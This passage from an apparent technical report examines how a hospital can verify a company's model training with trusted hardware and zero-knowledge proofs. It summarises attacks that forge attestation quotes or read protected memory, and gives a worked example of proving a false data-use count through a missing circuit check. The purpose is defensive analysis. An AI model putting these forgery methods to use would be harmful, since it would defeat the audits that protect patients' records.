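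*DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (September 2026), describes an interposer that makes memory discard selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it was the first such attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. In TDX's default mode, the researchers read another virtual machine's memory and then restored its state, leaving no sign of tampering. They also replaced the launch measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves, even in TDX's stronger memory-protection mode.

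The replaced measurement is the more serious result for the hospital because the Trainer always starts the virtual machine. The Trainer could launch a program that copies the records and replace its measurement with the approved program's. The processor would then sign the false quote with its real key, so the Trainer would not have to steal one.

Other attacks need no extra equipment, only control of the host's software, which the Trainer has anyway:

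- Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, in *StackWarp*, showed how a host can alter a running program inside an AMD virtual machine without reading its memory.
- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *Fabricked*, gained read and write access to a victim's memory on AMD hardware and forged attestation reports.
- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. They call the last stage of their attack BadFuse.

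| Attack | Products | What the researchers obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Secrets in memory, including attestation keys | Up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory | About $50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and secrets inside AMD virtual machines | Under $1,000 |
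| StackWarp (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Control of programs in the virtual machine | None |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, forged reports | None |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Forged reports for any firmware version | None |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | On TDX, access to protected memory and forged measurements. Less on AMD | $159 in parts |

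### Why excluding physical attacks matters here

Chip makers treat software attacks as flaws to fix. AMD's bulletin for Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, announces firmware updates for the affected Zen 5 products. AMD released updates against StackWarp in July and October 2025, months before the researchers published the attack, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

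Intel and AMD have treated several physical attacks as out of scope. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD ruled out mitigations for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies also consider DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. But AMD has provided fixes for at least one physical attack that it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fixes, dated December 2025, as an extra layer of defence.

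Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a public cloud. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that an attacker has to install an interposer on the machine itself, which is harder in a well-guarded data centre. However, De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities as possible routes of attack.

But the hospital's Trainer owns the machines, so its staff can open a server at any time, and DDRop takes only minutes to install. The parts cost about $160, the same as 80 hours on one GPU at $2 an hour. Any Trainer that can afford to train a language model can afford the attack. The threat model behind its quotes assumes that the Trainer won't attempt it.

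Protected GPUs do not solve the problem, because an attacker who compromises the virtual machine on the CPU does not need to open the GPU. An H100's memory sits in the same package as its processor, so probing it is difficult and could destroy the chip. But Gu and colleagues note that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full power to configure it.

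### Location checks and revocation

If the hardware cannot resist someone with physical access, the Verifier can consider who has that access. Intel suggests that owners identify the platforms they control by showing which platform certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check whether a machine is in a secure cloud facility, and that others are building lists of individual processors they will trust. The hospital could list the processors in a cloud company's guarded data centre and release its key only to those.

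A list of approved machines also limits the damage from a stolen key. A Verifier who accepts any up-to-date Intel machine depends on the least secure one in the world, because a key stolen from that machine can sign quotes for a run anywhere. With a list, a key from an unlisted machine is useless. But a list doesn't protect against the Trainer if the machines are in the Trainer's own building, so the Trainer would have to rent hardware from someone with no stake in its model.

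SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can redirect a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine. The group tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The protocol checks which software is running but not which machine it is running on, so the hospital also needs to check the identity of the processor that receives its key.

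When the flaw is in firmware, the usual response is to update it and reject quotes from older versions. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* calls this process a TCB Recovery, after the trusted computing base, the set of components that a Verifier has to trust. AMD builds the version into the key itself. In simplified form, each chip has a root secret, and the key for firmware version $n$ comes from hashing that secret $255 - n$ times:

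$$k_n = H^{255-n}(\text{root})$$

Version 11's key comes from 244 hashes and version 10's from 245. Hashing version 11's key once more gives version 10's key, but nobody can reverse the hash to get version 11's key from version 10's. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore cannot sign reports for newer firmware.

Shen and Qin got around this on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, by extracting the root secret, which lets an attacker compute the key for every version, including unreleased ones. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack first has to exploit a previously disclosed flaw. This is unconvincing because AMD's protection against that flaw relied on Verifiers using attestation to reject the old firmware, and BadFuse defeats that check. A cautious Verifier should stop accepting Milan processors.

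Intel has indicated that new microcode (the processor's internal, updatable instructions) cannot fix how current chips encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* adds that the desktop version of SGX resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. According to the paper, a robust hardware fix is unlikely soon.

### Enclaves that hold no secrets

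A memory leak does little harm if the enclave has nothing to hide from its operator. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues based sealed-glass proofs on this idea. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the host can look inside the enclave but cannot interfere, and the hardware attests to the result. This suits a Trainer that owns its data and only has to keep it from others. But the original design ran on SGX, which keeps its attestation key in the protected memory of another enclave. Anyone who can read that memory can steal the key and forge the evidence.

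Guo and colleagues' VerifiableFL, a system for federated learning, removes this weakness with what they call exclaves. An exclave protects the program and its data from being changed, but not from being read. The only secret is the attestation key, which stays in a separate security processor that software cannot access. The program writes its claim to a page of memory that only it and the security processor can use, and the security processor signs the claim. On AMD hardware, this would take a small firmware change, because a protected virtual machine currently uses its own secret key to communicate with the security processor.

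Each task in a training round runs in an exclave and produces a signed record containing hashes of its code, inputs and outputs. A dataset's hash is a salted Merkle root. An auditor links the records by matching the output hashes of one task to the input hashes of the next, which gives a graph from the datasets to the final model.

Suppose four hospitals train a model together, and each has to add noise to its updates for privacy. If someone alters an update on its way to the central server, its hash no longer matches, so the graph has no link between the hospital's record and the server's. If a hospital skips the noise, the graph links training directly to averaging. If the server ignores one hospital, that hospital's records have no link to the averaging step. Each hospital runs the exclaves that handle its own data, so a leak in one reveals only what its operator already had.

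The group tested the system with four participants and six small models, the largest with 124 million weights. Compared with unprotected training, VerifiableFL reduced throughput by 6% for DistilGPT2, almost 10% for GPT-2 and 11% for a small image network. Ordinary confidential virtual machines reduced it by 1% to 7%, so most of the remaining loss comes from signing the records and moving the model between exclaves. In a test with simulated records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, an auditor needed 19 seconds to verify the signatures and build the graph.

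The researchers could not change AMD's firmware, so these tests did not use real exclaves. Instead, a virtual security chip, a program inside the virtual machine, signed the records. Its key therefore sits in memory that an attacker might read. Guo and colleagues call this version's security slightly weaker, but against an attacker who can read protected memory, it has the same weakness as sealed-glass proofs.

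The full design would still depend on the hardware's integrity, so an attack like StackWarp could produce false records. It would also depend on the security processor. Guo and colleagues exclude physical extraction of its keys as too expensive, but Shen and Qin later extracted the keys on Milan processors with software alone. The VerifiableFL tests used Milan processors in the machines without GPUs.

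If a hospital runs the training itself, exclaves could help show the company that the hospital followed the agreed procedure. They do not help the hospital hide its records from the company when the company runs the training.

### How a proof of a false claim can pass

A zero-knowledge proof has no hardware key to steal, but a mistake in its circuit can let a Trainer prove something false. Suppose the circuit for the 5% cap gives each medical record a mark of 1 if the run used it and 0 if it did not, then adds up the marks. If the designers forget the check that every mark is 0 or 1, a Trainer that used 800 medical records can give an unused one a mark of −300. The total is then 500, and the proof passes. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, point out that such forgeries are hard to detect because the Verifier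 sees only the proof.

Software can also implement the Fiat–Shamir transform incorrectly. The transform makes a proof non-interactive by hashing the Trainer's messages to get the random numbers. If the software leaves the commitment to a matrix out of the hash, the Trainer can learn the random point before choosing that matrix.

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the method can fail even without such a mistake. They studied a widely used proof system that checks a computation layer by layer with sumchecks, as many provers for machine learning do. For any hash function, they showed how to build a circuit for which a cheating prover can prove a false output. They also showed how to turn any circuit into one that computes the same results but lets the prover claim an output of its choice.

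The attack depends on a specially built circuit that computes the same hash function as the proof system. An auditor who writes the circuit, or at least reviews its structure as well as its results, is therefore much safer than one who accepts whatever the Trainer supplies. Training circuits often contain a hash function to check Merkle paths, for example, so using a different one to generate the proof's random numbers is a sensible precaution. The auditor can also avoid the problem by sending the Trainer its own random numbers, but then the proof will convince only that auditor.

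A proof can also correctly show that training followed the wrong rule, for example when the circuit omits the declared weight decay. Only comparing the circuit with the manifest can reveal the mismatch.

If a proof turns out to be flawed, the Trainer can prove the same run again with a corrected circuit, as long as it has kept the data and checkpoints and can repeat the steps exactly. Hardware flaws can't be repaired this way, because the Trainer cannot obtain a trustworthy quote for a run that has already finished. Nor can anyone make leaked records secret again.

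### Removing checks without opening a hole

Designers have a strong incentive to leave out checks because each one adds proving time. Many checks are unnecessary. If one layer checks that a value is between 0 and 255 and the next checks that the same value is between 0 and 127, the circuit does not need the looser check. Software that converts models into circuits produces such duplicates because it builds each operation separately, with every check the operation might need on its own.

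Deciding which checks to remove is harder than it looks. Take a circuit with these three conditions, modulo 101:

$$x + y = 10, \qquad 0 \le x \le 10, \qquad 0 \le y \le 10$$

The designers can remove either range check, because it follows from the equation and the other check. But if they remove both, $x = 50$ and $y = 61$ will pass, because their sum, 111, wraps around to 10.

Xue and colleagues' tool, published in September 2026, avoids this problem. It works out what the constraints imply about each value, such as its range, and records which constraints support each conclusion. It removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply everything the check enforced, without circular reasoning.

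The group tested the tool on circuits of up to 25.3 million constraints from two widely used programs, ezkl and zkml. The tool removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and up to 48.7%. Proving time fell by 33.4% on average and by up to 72.8%. Existing optimisers removed at most 0.4% of the constraints, because they analyse the form of each constraint and not what the others imply.

All these circuits were for inference. Training circuits also contain many range checks, for example for AdamW's divisions and square roots, so they may offer similar savings, but nobody has measured this. The smaller circuit is guaranteed to reject everything the original would have rejected, but it will also lack any check that the original lacked.

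### Which claims survive

The table shows what the hospital can still rely on after each failure. It assumes the strongest certificate, in which the training loop and the prover both run in an enclave that covers the CPU and the GPU, the proof covers every step, and the enclave's quote and the proof refer to the same run and weights. A broken TEE lets the Trainer read its memory and forge its quotes, and a broken proof system accepts false statements. "Data access" means that the declared run used only the agreed records and kept to the cap.

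| | Code identity | Data access | Settings | Arithmetic | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | Holds, from the quote | Holds. The enclave blocks violations and the proof confirms compliance | Holds, from both | Holds, from both | Holds against the Trainer and the Verifier |
| TEE broken | Lost | Holds for the declared run, but nothing stops the Trainer from using the records in other runs | Holds, from the proof | Holds, from the proof | Lost against the Trainer, holds against the Verifier |
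| Proof broken | Holds | Holds, from the enclave | Holds, from the enclave | Holds, from the enclave | Holds, unless the flaw also makes the proof leak its private inputs |
| Both broken | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost against the Trainer, and possibly against the Verifier |

Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs independently support claims about the settings, arithmetic and data in the declared run, but using both adds security only if the auditor requires both. Suppose each mechanism has a 5% chance of an undetected flaw that the Trainer can exploit, and the flaws are unrelated. If the auditor requires a valid quote and a valid proof, the Trainer needs both flaws, which has a 0.25% chance. If the auditor accepts either one, a single flaw is enough, and the chance rises to 9.75%, compared with 5% for one mechanism alone.

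Designs with less overhead also weaken or remove the second safeguard on the arithmetic. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, the enclave contained only the sampler and the front end, so the arithmetic depends on the proof alone. PAL\*M has no proof, so only the hardware protects its arithmetic. If the Trainer proves only a sample of steps, the proof is a second safeguard mainly against the kinds of cheating that the sample would probably catch.

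Some errors defeat both mechanisms. False tags will make both the enclave's count and the circuit's count wrong. If the manifest contains the wrong learning rate, both mechanisms will enforce it. If one tool generates both the training program and the circuit, a single bug can put the same mistake in each. For redundancy, the program and the circuit should be written and reviewed by different people, each starting from the manifest.

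Code identity and secrecy from the Trainer depend on the hardware alone, and adding a proof creates another way for the records to leak. If the hospital cannot accept that risk on hardware in the company's building, it has to keep the records on machines that it controls or that a third party guards.

If both mechanisms fail, the hashes that the parties published before training still commit them to the manifest, the dataset and the starting weights. An auditor whom both sides trust with the data and weights could then repeat all or part of the run and compare the results.
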